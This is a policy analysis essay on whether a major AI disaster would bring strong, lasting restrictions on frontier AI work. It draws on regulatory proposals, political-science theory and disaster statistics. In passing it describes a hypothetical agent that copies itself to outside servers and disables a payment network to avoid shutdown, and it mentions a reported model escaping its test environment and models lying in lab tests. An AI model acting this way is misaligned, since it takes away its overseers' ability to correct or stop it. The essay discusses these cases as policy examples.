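# How strong and how lasting the political reaction to a major AI disaster would be

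## What a forecast of political reaction must predict

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. It can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies build such models. An AI disaster is a sudden, widely noticed event that does grave harm and that people attribute at least partly to an AI system. It would probably be what political scientists call a focusing event, a shock that pushes a problem up the agenda of the public and of policymakers at about the same time. Legislators might then pass laws, regulators might order a model off the market, courts might award damages and investors might sell their shares.

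A political backlash need not slow the development of stronger models. Most frontier work, meaning the research, training and internal testing that produce the most capable models, happens before customers see the result, so a government can ban a product while the laboratory that built it continues its frontier work. A forecast that predicts only "a backlash" leaves out whether this work would slow, which matters most for the course of AI.

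### From research to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review set up by governments with contributions from more than 100 experts, divides the making of an AI system into six stages, from collecting data to monitoring a product already in use. Four stages are enough for thinking about restrictions: training, internal testing and use, release, and use by customers.

Training starts with pre-training, in which developers feed a model billions or trillions of examples until it picks up general patterns. One run lasts weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, so any policy on access to computing power ("compute") affects this stage unusually strongly. A government could cap the compute in a single run, or stop large runs altogether. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe several such limits in *How to pace the US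 frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The simplest is a temporary pause, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to run finished models for customers. A milder version would require companies to devote at least 70 percent of compute to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research that they publish, leaving about 5 percent for everything else.

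After pre-training, developers refine the model in post-training, partly through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from this stage, so a cap that counted only pre-training would miss much frontier work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. A legislature could make that a legal requirement instead of imposing a cap.

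Next, employees test the model and begin to use it, sometimes long before customers can. This is usually called internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as deployment within the company that develops the system. It counts as frontier work when the model helps design or train its successors, a use that *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) singles out as potentially concerning. Internal versions can also have fewer safeguards. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts released systems, which have content filters and training to refuse harmful requests, with "helpful-only" internal models that comply with any request and may be able to launch training runs themselves. A government could require tests before internal use begins, or human oversight of automated research. It could also, as Lifland and colleagues suggest, let companies automate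 AI research only with models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine.

Most people picture regulation as applying when a model is released. A licensing law would forbid a company to release a model without official approval, and a testing law would require an evaluation first. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe a US Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, that would create a full licensing regime. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the Trump administration already runs what is in effect a licensing system. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the system is officially voluntary, and that the White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not published the text by mid-October.

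Once customers have a model, a government can forbid particular uses, such as running a power station or prescribing drugs, and leave the model on sale. It can also order a shutdown. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) covers a House proposal that would let the Department of Homeland Security do so in certain emergencies. But some developers let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and nobody can recall those copies after a shutdown order. Liability, the duty to pay for harm, usually takes effect at this stage too, although a company that expects to pay has a reason to take care much earlier.

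American AI law in force in 2026 mainly requires disclosure. California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that California's law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such obligations mostly apply once a company releases a model to outsiders. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its compliance document for California and EU law, covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only "in some cases".

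Draft federal laws would cover earlier stages of AI development. One, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares with the state laws, would require developers' published frameworks to cover decisions about internal use. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a House discussion draft, goes much further. Hashim and colleagues report that it would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, and would let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. It has one Republican sponsor. If a disaster struck soon, Congress could therefore choose from written proposals for nearly every stage, though any of them might lack the votes to pass.

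### Strength, duration and stage

A forecast must separately predict how strong the reaction will be, how long it will last and which stage it will affect. Strength depends on how much activity a restriction covers and how tightly it binds, which is easy to overestimate from a headline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed US framework centred on a mandatory government evaluation before release. The evaluator could not block a release, and the company could go ahead if the evaluator missed its deadline. Such a rule constrains companies only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up.

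Duration means how long a restriction is both in force and enforced, since a law may stay in force for years after inspectors stop visiting. The starting date also matters. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would begin only after 18 months. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as a targeted one for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". As the sponsors present the bill, the power that would take effect soonest is therefore also the narrowest.

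A strong or lasting reaction may do little to slow frontier AI work. If a government took every public chatbot offline for two weeks, the reaction would be strong but short, and training could continue throughout. A permanent duty to file safety reports on each training run would apply directly to frontier work but might barely slow it.

### Accident, misuse and loss of control

The kind of disaster probably affects which stage a government targets. In an accident, nobody intends harm and the system does its assigned job badly. For example, an AI system managing a regional power grid might misread its sensors during a heatwave and cut electricity to several hospitals. In misuse, people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, as when a small group gets a model to help it poison a city's water supply. In a loss of control, a system causes harm by acting against the wishes of the people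 who run it. An agent that a company is testing might copy itself to outside servers and disable a payment network to stop engineers from shutting it down.

Writers define these categories differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts both accidents and loss of control under "malfunctions", and uses "loss of control" only for systems that are outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. An escaped agent that engineers catch within a day does not meet that definition, but it counts as loss of control under the broader meaning if it does harm.

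Each type of event suggests a different remedy. After the grid failure, the obvious response is to restrict AI in power networks. After the poisoning, politicians would ask why the company released a model that helped, and there would be pressure for stricter safeguards and licensing. Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar division in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. In his account, misuse depends on a developer's safeguards and how it tests them, while loss of control depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see inside the model, and whether it will hold a model back. The runaway agent gives the most direct reason to restrict frontier work, since it did its damage before release and a ban on sales would not have prevented that damage. This is only a tendency, because investigators may take months to establish which type of event took place,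 and politicians may not wait for them.

### Counting the work lost

A simple piece of accounting turns a predicted reaction into an amount of frontier work:

**work lost = (length of halt in months × share of frontier work covered × share not moved elsewhere) − later catch-up in months**

Coverage is the fraction of the world's frontier work that the halt applies to. Some of that work may move to another country or to a company outside the rule, so the third term includes only work that stops rather than moves. Catch-up is the lost progress that developers make up after the halt, for instance because researchers used the halt to plan better experiments and then ran them faster than they otherwise would have.

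A six-month moratorium would be major news but might delay the field by only about seven weeks. In an invented example, the halt covers 70 percent of frontier work, half of the covered work moves elsewhere, and developers later regain half a month. The delay is then 6 × 0.70 × 0.50 − 0.5, or 1.6 months.

The cases below, all equally invented, change one or two terms at a time.

| Case | Halt (months) | Share covered | Share not moved | Catch-up (months) | Work lost (months) |
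|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 6 | 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| Little work moves elsewhere | 6 | 70% | 90% | 0.5 | 3.3 |
| Halt lasts two years | 24 | 70% | 50% | 0.5 | 7.9 |
| Halt applies to releases and barely touches training | 6 | 5% | 50% | 0 | 0.15 |

In the last row, the reaction lasts as long as in the first and might look just as dramatic to the public, but it delays the field by less than five days. A long ban on releases would also cut the revenue that pays for training, so a fuller account would use a higher coverage figure. To apply the formula to restrictions that slow work without stopping it, we can convert them to an equivalent full halt. For example, a rule that slows all frontier work by a tenth for three years equals a full halt of 3.6 months, before any displacement or catch-up.

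A longer halt gives companies more time to move, so the third row, which holds displacement constant, probably overstates the loss. Displacement is also the most disputed term. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He favours a deliberate slowdown alongside talks with China and continued export controls. Lifland and colleagues argue that American limits would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. Their argument works well for a rival that mostly copies, because training on another model's outputs is not enough to pass the frontier. It is weaker for a rival with strong research of its own, and weaker still if researchers and money move abroad.

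The result is an average for the whole field, and the leading developer's delay may be very different. In the starting example, the leader loses 5.5 months if the halt covers it and it cannot move, but nothing if it is in an exempt country. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported a halt at a single company after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. The formula counts such a halt only in proportion to that company's share of the world's frontier work. When a given capability first appears also depends on the leader's rivals. If the leader falls 5.5 months behind schedule and an exempt rival was originally two months behind it, the rival gets there first and the capability appears only two months late.

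### Why forecasts of AI need an answer, and where one could come from

Most forecasts of AI progress extend trends in compute, data and algorithms. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a slowdown, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration as all plausible between now and 2030, and says a slowdown might result from, for example, shortages of data or energy. A political halt could also cause a slowdown. If AI systems speed up AI research, a later moratorium would prevent more progress than one of the same length imposed when people did the work unaided.

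Some people expect a warning shot, an event short of the worst case that makes governments take a larger danger seriously, and plan to leave the hardest measures until then. Their plan works only if the political reaction is strong, lasts, and extends to the training of AI models.

Theory cannot show that a disaster would slow the race to build AI. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models developers racing towards human-level AI, where the winner gets nearly everything. The model assumes that a disaster would harm the leader and the follower equally, so a warning shot that raises everyone's estimate of the harm leaves the pressure to deploy first unchanged. If each developer thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the warning shot speeds up the race. The pressure eases only if the shock is severe enough for regulators to change the payoffs, for instance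 by making developers liable for the damage. The model assumes this response rather than predicting it, so it cannot be used to forecast whether regulators would act.

Each of the other kinds of evidence helps to estimate some terms of the formula but is of little use for the rest. Statistics on many past disasters can show how often lawmakers act, but the number of laws passed is a poor measure of the months of research lost. Histories of other technologies record how long halts lasted. They are less useful for estimating displacement, because a company can copy a model to another country but cannot copy a reactor. Share prices respond within hours, but they track expected profits, which a ban on sales may hurt far more than a limit on training. Experiments on blame can cleanly separate the effects of an accident from those of misuse, although the participants have not suffered any loss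 themselves. The record of real AI incidents concerns the right technology but mostly much smaller harms. Forecasters and players of crisis exercises can address the exact question, but they have no comparable AI disaster to check their answers against.

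## Theories of when a disaster changes policy and whether the change lasts

Political scientists have spent four decades studying why some disasters lead to new laws and others only to hearings. Most of their work is about the United States, and hardly any of it is about a technology that improves as fast as AI. It still explains reasonably well what conditions are needed for a disaster to lead to a new rule, and what makes the rule last.

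### Kingdon's three streams

The best-known account is in John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*, which drew on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. Kingdon described policymaking as three largely independent streams. In the problem stream, officials notice a problem because a statistic worsens, a programme fails or a disaster strikes. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals, often years before anyone in power wants them. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the balance of parties and the demands of interest groups. A policy window opens when a recognised problem, a workable proposal and favourable politics coincide. People whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs must then connect the proposal to the problem before the window closes.

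A disaster acts mainly on the problem stream. It can also change the public mood, but it cannot supply a well-drafted law, so legislators turn to proposals that already exist. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, notes that the political right had wanted many, if not most, of its provisions for years. The official commission on the attacks reported in 2004, well after the main laws had passed.

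Attention can therefore jump without much change in policy. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, stress that policy may change dramatically only when policymakers are both willing and able to solve the problem. Policy windows also close easily. According to a summary of Kingdon from the Commons Library, a resource for campaigners, they can close when the crisis passes, the problem seems fixed, a key official leaves, or no single proposal emerges as the favourite.

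Kingdon's theory implies that the scale of a reaction depends on the available proposals as well as on the number of deaths. Of the AI proposals already drafted, those requiring disclosure and testing before release are closer to existing law than those limiting training, so a testing law would probably pass more easily after a disaster than a cap on compute. The theory is much less useful for predicting whether a policy will last, because it explains how governments adopt policies but little about what happens afterward.

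### Which disasters get a reaction

Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) defined focusing events more strictly and applied the idea to earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A *potential* focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm or reveals possible future harm, and the harm affects a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously" (quoted in DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, *During Disaster*, 2021). Birkland added "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention an event will attract.

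A blackout caused by an AI system would fit this definition well. A loss of control inside a laboratory might not, because the company would know first, perhaps by weeks, and could prepare its own account of what happened.

Birkland found that visible damage strongly affects whether a disaster changes policy. The Exxon Valdez oil spill, which produced pictures of oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness, ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress. The accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant did no visible damage and had less concrete results. The organisation of the policy community (the officials, companies and campaigners who work on an issue) also affects the response. After the spill, environmental groups testified to Congress more often than before and oil companies less often. Nuclear companies were much more willing to testify about Three Mile Island, and argued that the accident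 showed the backup systems had worked. Birkland attributes the difference partly to the ambiguous damage and partly to a nuclear debate that had polarised long before the accident.

On this account, the political reaction to an AI disaster would be strongest if the disaster caused obvious physical harm and organised critics faced an industry that preferred to stay quiet. AI companies seem unlikely to stay quiet. If engineers caught an escaped agent before it did much damage, its developer could say, as the nuclear companies did, that the safeguards had worked.

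A disaster tends to produce many rival explanations, most of which lead to no change in policy. Birkland originally assumed that a disaster makes its causes clearer, but later abandoned the idea. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, people blamed guns, video games, lax parenting and much else. Congress responded with harsher penalties and money for school security, among the few measures that were both within its power and politically feasible. If governments mostly use the powers they already have, an AI disaster in a hospital or a power grid would tend to produce rules for hospitals or power grids.

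A large reaction can also change the wrong things. Birkland, in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era*, argues that emergency services coped reasonably well on September 11. Congress still moved the federal emergency agency into a new department focused on terrorism, and that focus left the country worse at handling natural disasters.

A long crisis can open several windows for policy change, according to DeLeo and colleagues. They counted eleven American laws on COVID-19 between March and the third quarter of 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. The laws paid for relief, testing and care, or loosened existing programmes. None tried to prevent another pandemic, though preventive laws might have come in a later window. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events seldom opened a window but repeated experience did. A third or fourth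 AI incident might therefore produce more law than the first.

### What survives when attention fades

In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first the public is not yet worried about a problem that concerns experts. A crisis then alarms people and makes them enthusiastic about solving it. They gradually realise what a solution would cost, and their interest declines. Finally the issue enters "a twilight realm of lesser attention" (Downs, quoted in a summary by the political scientist Cahn).

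Downs's theory implies that public demand for action is strong at first and weakens once people see how much it will cost. But a law can outlast the public concern that produced it. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) found that organisational activity peaked when public concern was highest or just afterwards, which suggests that governments do much of their organising while people are still paying attention. The timetable of an AI law would therefore matter. The 18-month delay before most of the SAFE AI Act takes effect would give companies time to lobby against it while far less of the public is watching.

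The political scientist Eric Patashnik gives the fullest account of why some reforms last. Patashnik's *Reforms at Risk* (2008) follows major American reforms after their passage, in areas such as tax, farm subsidies and airlines, and finds that some lasted while others quietly eroded. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Patashnik gives three reasons a reform survives: it creates groups with a stake in keeping it, it leads people or companies to make investments that would lose value if it ended, and it weakens or divides its opponents.

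Reforms often last because they change the institutions that opponents could use to reverse them. Patashnik and Zelizer, in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013), contrast two American cases. When Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, it also abolished the board that had protected them from competition, so the airlines had no agency through which to restore the old system. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many loopholes but left the procedures for writing tax law unchanged, and lobbyists gradually won new loopholes.

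Patashnik also cites research finding that, in each of its first ten years, a new federal programme has a 4 to 5 percent chance of being changed or ended, and about a 1 percent chance of being ended. If those risks stay constant, 34 to 40 percent of programmes are changed or ended within a decade, and just under 10 percent are ended. These figures describe spending programmes, whose recipients have a reason to defend them. A restriction may have fewer defenders and so could be more fragile.

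A limit on training looks weak by each of Patashnik's criteria. It would impose large, immediate costs on a few rich companies, while its benefit, a lower risk of a future catastrophe, would be spread thinly and hard to see. Few businesses would depend on it, and the companies would still have the staff and chips to resume. A licensing system has better prospects because it would employ inspectors and create work for auditors, and companies that had already paid for compliance might want to keep the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Requiring expensive monitoring hardware, for instance, could make a training limit more durable, because suppliers would want to keep selling the hardware. Reforms with diffuse benefits can still take hold, and Patashnik and Zelizer count the Clean Air Act among those that did.

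They also warn that a law's origin in a crisis can become a weakness. Their example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened American financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Once markets recovered, opponents could call it a response to a problem that no longer existed. Opponents of an AI law could make the same argument after several quiet years, especially if newer models seemed safer than the one that caused the disaster.

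### Criteria for an AI warning shot

In 2026, writers who favour an immediate halt to frontier development proposed eight criteria for a warning shot that leads to effective action. The event must be *likely* to happen and *timely*, coming while prevention is still possible. It must be *visceral*, *sudden* and *unexpected*, so that people feel it as a single shock and revise their beliefs. People must see AI as a cause, whether or not it was one (*attribution*), and the event must make them hostile to further AI development rather than keen on it (*backlash*). A well-formed policy must also already exist and have well-placed advocates (*response availability*).

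The writers applied the first seven criteria to several kinds of event and reached mostly pessimistic conclusions. They left out response availability because it depends little on the event itself.

| Event | Main strengths | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic caused with AI's help | Visceral, sudden and unexpected | AI's role is hard to prove; AI would help fight the disease; governments may be too overwhelmed to act in time |
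| AI in military command | Already happening | Secret and gradual; armed forces see mainly benefits |
| Armed robots used against people | Frightening images | People get used to each step; blame may fall on police or manufacturers; robots spare soldiers' lives |
| Much better drones through AI-written software | Could alarm security officials | Likely to attract more military investment in AI |
| AI-assisted attack on infrastructure | Likely and disruptive; AI's role is fairly easy to detect | People already expect cyberattacks; companies offer AI as the defence |

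The writers conclude that there may well be no warning shot that produces an adequate response. Their grades are judgements rather than measurements, and the conclusion suits people who want action now. The analysis leaves for later work the case of an AI system escaping human control, which bears most directly on training. The criteria are still useful because they show how an event can be horrifying and still not produce an adequate political response. They also conflict with each other, since the more often experts predict a type of attack, the less it will surprise anyone.

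A separate comparison of past crises asks when a warning shot leads to an international agreement. Agreement matters for the formula given earlier, because a rule that binds every major country leaves frontier work with nowhere to move. The comparison found five helpful conditions:

- an international institution with technical expertise and the trust of rival states
- clear evidence of what caused the harm
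- harm that crosses borders
- political incentives that favour cooperation
- a solution that governments can adopt quickly

The effort to protect the ozone layer is the clearest success. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases might destroy the layer, and industry resisted regulation for about a decade. Scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. By then the UN's environment programme had prepared the negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had substitutes to sell. COVID-19 did far more harm and produced a weaker agreement. Governments took more than three years to negotiate the 2025 pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States.

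There are too few cases to tell which of the five conditions are necessary, and knowledge of the outcomes may have influenced the choice of conditions. Most of them would still be hard to meet for AI. Investigators may struggle to work out why a model acted as it did, the United States and China are competing for the lead, and AI has no counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, through which states agreed two conventions within months of the Chernobyl disaster.

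### From a disaster to restraint

The argument that a disaster will bring restraint has five premises:

1. A serious disaster happens while governments can still act.
2. The public and officials see AI as a cause.
3. They conclude that building stronger AI is dangerous.
4. Governments restrict frontier work as well as products.
5. The restrictions last.

The whole argument may be implausible even if each of its five premises is plausible. If each premise had a 70 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the chance that all five held would be about 17 percent. At 90 percent each, it would be 59 percent. These numbers are illustrative and apply to a single disaster. Several disasters would give governments more chances to act.

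*Will there be warning shots?*, a 2025 supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would not make a clumsy first attempt that people could survive and learn from. A survivable disaster would therefore almost certainly involve a weaker system, and people could reasonably doubt what it showed about stronger ones. The argument is less persuasive if capabilities grow gradually, because moderately capable systems might then fail in revealing ways.

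What people blame for a disaster depends heavily on what they already believe. In the power-grid failure imagined earlier, the first reports might blame the heatwave, old cables or foreign hackers. Investigators might identify the AI system months later, after many people had settled on another explanation. Even if everyone agreed on the facts, people who already feared AI would take the failure as a warning, while those who distrusted the power company would blame bad management. The supplement uses the phrase "a collective shrug" for the reaction to earlier warning signs, such as models that lied or tried to escape in laboratory tests.

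Prior beliefs can also enlarge a reaction. The supplement's example is the American invasion of Iraq after September 11. Iraq's government was largely unrelated to the attacks, but some American officials already wanted to topple it and used the attacks as an opportunity. Similarly, a modest AI disaster could lead to sweeping limits on training if enough officials already wanted them. This objection therefore makes the reaction harder to predict, but it doesn't show that the reaction would be small.

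A more serious difficulty is that a disaster might speed up AI development. If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, companies could argue that the country urgently needed better AI to design vaccines. They could also argue that the model had helped only because it was not capable enough to detect the misuse, so the remedy was a more capable one. Anthropic made a similar argument after it disrupted a largely automated hacking campaign that used its model in 2025, saying that the same abilities were crucial for defence.

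The argument that AI is needed for defence is strongest after misuse, because attackers will keep improving their tools regardless of the law. It does not justify unlimited training, since a government could use existing models for defence while restricting the next generation. But few politicians would want to slow their own country's laboratories if a rival state had caused the harm. The argument is weaker after a loss of control, because the developer's own system would be the threat. Companies could still ask for more AI to monitor AI, though that is compatible with a pause in training.

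Even if the public blames a technology for a disaster, governments may not restrict the research behind it. Scientists still dispute whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory accident. The supplement argues that even a small chance that it did should have been enough to end research that makes viruses more dangerous, especially since few scientists do such work. As of August 2025, that research continued largely unrestricted around the world, although the United States seemed inclined to stop publicly funding it. Frontier AI has far more money behind it and many more customers than this research does.

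### Whether a disaster is necessary

Some advocates of AI restrictions reply that all these comparisons use the wrong cases. An oil spill or a plane crash rarely threatens the politicians who must respond, so they can wait until public anger forces them to act. A single AI incident might kill everyone, including politicians. If leaders came to believe this, the advocates argue, they would act before a catastrophe, as they would if war with a rival power were possible. Their main precedent is nuclear weapons, because governments understood how destructive these would be before anyone had detonated one. They add that concern about AI has grown quickly since the start of 2026, and that job losses could create political pressure without any disaster.

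Self-interest could change the politics, but leaders must first believe in the danger. Many people find a prediction less convincing than an event they have watched, and politicians hear confident experts on both sides. Leaders who believe that AI is extremely powerful may also race to build it, unless they believe that its builders cannot control it. Governments that foresaw the atomic bomb raced to build it because they feared that an enemy would get there first. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted disarmament, but they could not agree on terms and built thousands of warheads.

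Because restraint could also come without a disaster, the work lost to a political reaction has to be measured against what would have happened without the disaster. If growing alarm would have produced a limit on training in 2029 anyway, and a disaster produces the same limit in 2028, the disaster accounts for one year of restriction, however long the limit lasts.

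## Statistical studies of attention and lawmaking after disasters

Researchers cannot tell from a single disaster what would have happened without it. In 1969 oil and debris caught fire on a river in Cleveland, and three years later Congress passed the Clean Water Act, but it was passing other environmental laws in those years too. Statistical studies address this problem by comparing many events and by looking for places, people or votes that a disaster did not affect. Their results suggest that disasters fairly reliably lead to attention and proposals, but much less reliably to stricter laws.

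### When other news gets in the way

Public attention can change how a government responds to disasters of the same severity. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, Eisensee and Strömberg (2007) studied 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. A US aid office sent relief after 19 percent of them, and the main US television networks covered about 10 percent.

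Severe disasters attract both reporters and aid, so comparing covered disasters with ignored ones would be misleading. Eisensee and Strömberg therefore used two measures of how crowded the news was. One was whether the Olympic Games were on, and the other was how many minutes newscasts spent on their top three stories in the 40 days after a disaster. The Olympics do not affect how deadly a distant flood is, so if disasters during the Games get less relief, the likely reason is that fewer Americans heard about them.

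Disasters were less likely to get relief when they competed with other news. A disaster during the Olympics had to kill three times as many people as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of relief, and a disaster in the busiest news period had to kill about six times as many as one in the quietest. For disasters that were only just newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by around 70 percentage points, though this estimate is imprecise. Averaged over all disasters, the effect was probably no more than 16 points, because the worst disasters get relief regardless of coverage and many small ones never do.

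Competing news would therefore matter most for a medium-sized AI incident. On September 11, 2001, the top three news segments ran for 90 minutes, compared with an average of just under eight minutes, and an AI catastrophe on that scale would push almost everything else off the air. A software failure that killed a dozen hospital patients in an election week might get little response. Disaster relief was also an easy decision, since an ambassador could release up to $25,000 by declaring a disaster. Attention alone would probably do less to bring about a limit on AI training, which needs votes in both chambers of Congress.

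News coverage also depends on the kind of harm. Almost 39,000 people would have to die in a food shortage to have the same chance of coverage as one person killed by a volcano. An AI system that slightly worsened medical decisions across a whole country could kill more people than a blackout and attract less notice. Research described in UC Davis' *What Is a Media Storm?* compared pairs of similar events, only one of which dominated the news for a week or more. Besides being dramatic, an event had to fit debates that were already under way and happen when the news agenda had room. People already argue about AI so much that a disaster would easily fit an existing debate.

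### More bills, but not always stricter laws

American mass shootings illustrate why the number of bills proposed after a disaster is a poor guide to the laws that pass. *The impact of mass shootings on gun policy* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2020) compared states after a shooting with the same states in other years and with states that had no shooting. A mass shooting raised the number of firearm bills introduced over the following year by about 15 percent. Republican-controlled legislatures then passed more laws that loosened gun restrictions, while Democratic-controlled legislatures showed no significant change in the laws they passed.

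Even a stricter law may have little effect. UCLA Anderson Review reports that more than 400 cities and towns in 20 states adopted resolutions against enforcing new firearm restrictions.

*Are Politicians Responsive to Mass Shootings?* (Chen and Kappelman, 2025) used a campaign group's ratings of more than 15,000 gun bills to place 14,585 state legislators on a scale from permissive to restrictive for each year from 2011 to 2022. It then compared changes among legislators who had a shooting in or near their district with changes among other legislators over the same period (difference-in-differences). Across 53 shootings, the average effect was close to zero. The results rule out an effect larger than about a fifth of a standard deviation, which would be a modest shift compared with the usual differences between legislators.

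This method would miss an effect that was the same for every legislator, so it does not prove that shootings have no effect on voting. The results do suggest that local grief rarely overcomes party loyalty. One California Republican told Chen and Kappelman that party leaders had warned that each tweet about gun control would add $1 million to the cost of defending the seat, although they could not confirm the story. Voters also divide by party. Frey and Kirk's *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Attitudes toward Gun Restrictions* used shootings that happened during a national survey and found that support for stricter permits rose only among Democrats, except after school shootings, when it rose in both parties.

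The parties had fixed positions on guns long before most of these shootings. American AI politics is less settled, and some AI bills have sponsors from both parties, so legislators may be freer to change their minds after a disaster. If the parties took opposite sides on AI before a disaster, legislators would lose much of that freedom, and the same disaster might lead one state to restrict AI companies and another to protect them.

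### When reformers ask for more

Kahn (2007), in *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?*, tested whether disasters changed votes in the US House of Representatives. He studied 380 environmental votes between 1973 and 2002. Fifteen came soon after one of five disasters: the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl nuclear accidents, the discovery of toxic waste at Love Canal, the Bhopal gas leak and the Exxon Valdez spill. Kahn compared each representative's votes on disaster-related measures with their votes on other environmental measures in the same year, using the latter as a rough guide to how they would have voted without the disaster.

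Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side on disaster-related measures than on other measures. Kahn suggests that reformers used the moment to propose more ambitious rules. Sponsors of disaster-related bills took the environmental side in 73 percent of their votes overall, compared with 57 percent for sponsors of other bills. In a slightly shorter sample, adjusting for the sponsor's record shrank the gap from 3.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.7. A disaster might therefore make every representative a little more willing to regulate, but a bill could still fail because its sponsor had become bolder than everyone else.

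After a disaster, representatives with no corporate campaign contributions were 5.7 percentage points more likely than usual to take the environmental side. Each ten-point increase in the share of a representative's funding that came from corporations lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points.

Some individual votes help indicate whether lawmakers would halt frontier AI work after a disaster. On November 29, 1979, eight months after Three Mile Island, the House voted 217 to 161 to make the nuclear regulator report which reactors met specific safety rules. The same day, it rejected a six-month moratorium on new construction permits by 254 to 135. The moratorium would have affected at most eight plants, and the regulator had already paused permits voluntarily. A decade later, after the Exxon Valdez spill, the House passed its final oil-spill bill by 375 to 5, but it had split almost evenly over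 how strict the liability rules should be. These votes suggest that disclosure rules would pass more easily after an AI disaster than limits on training.

### Why worse disasters may not bring more prevention

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries with later changes in each country's policies for reducing disaster risk, and found essentially no relationship. About three-quarters of the countries reported improvement between 2007 and 2015, so a country that improved its policy after a disaster might well have done so anyway. Governments rated their own progress, which could hide a modest effect.

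Galanis, Ricchiuti and Tippet (2026), in *Focusing attention, defocusing policy*, offer a possible reason. A disaster makes people more worried about the next one, but it also destroys resources and leaves officials with urgent repairs. Their example is a series of storms that struck Western Europe in 1990. The four countries with the most unusual number of storms passed fewer laws to limit climate change over the next decade than 12 others did, even though public concern about global warming tended to rise more where the damage was greater. This is weak evidence because the comparison covers only 16 countries. None of them had passed such a law in the 1980s, so there is little reason to be confident that the two groups would have passed laws at a similar rate without the storms.

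Voters may also give politicians the wrong incentives. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* reports that American voters reward the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, although a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

A limit on AI training would cost a government far less than rebuilding a flooded region, so a shortage of money should matter less after an AI disaster. A shortage of time could matter more, because if an AI-assisted attack shut down hospitals and payment systems, officials would spend the first weeks restoring them, when public interest was highest.

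### How fast attention and precautions fade

Downs's issue-attention cycle predicts that interest will fade but not how quickly. Several researchers have since measured the rate. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, tracked Wikipedia readership after aircraft crashes. On the English site, deadlier crashes drew more readers once the toll passed about 40, but interest in them faded as quickly as interest in less deadly ones. *Hurricanes and hashtags* (2020) measured online mentions of storms and found that attention to the largest ones fell quickly at first and then more slowly. *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point* (2022) describes the same pattern in Wikipedia readership for five kinds of event, with a small revival around the first anniversary.

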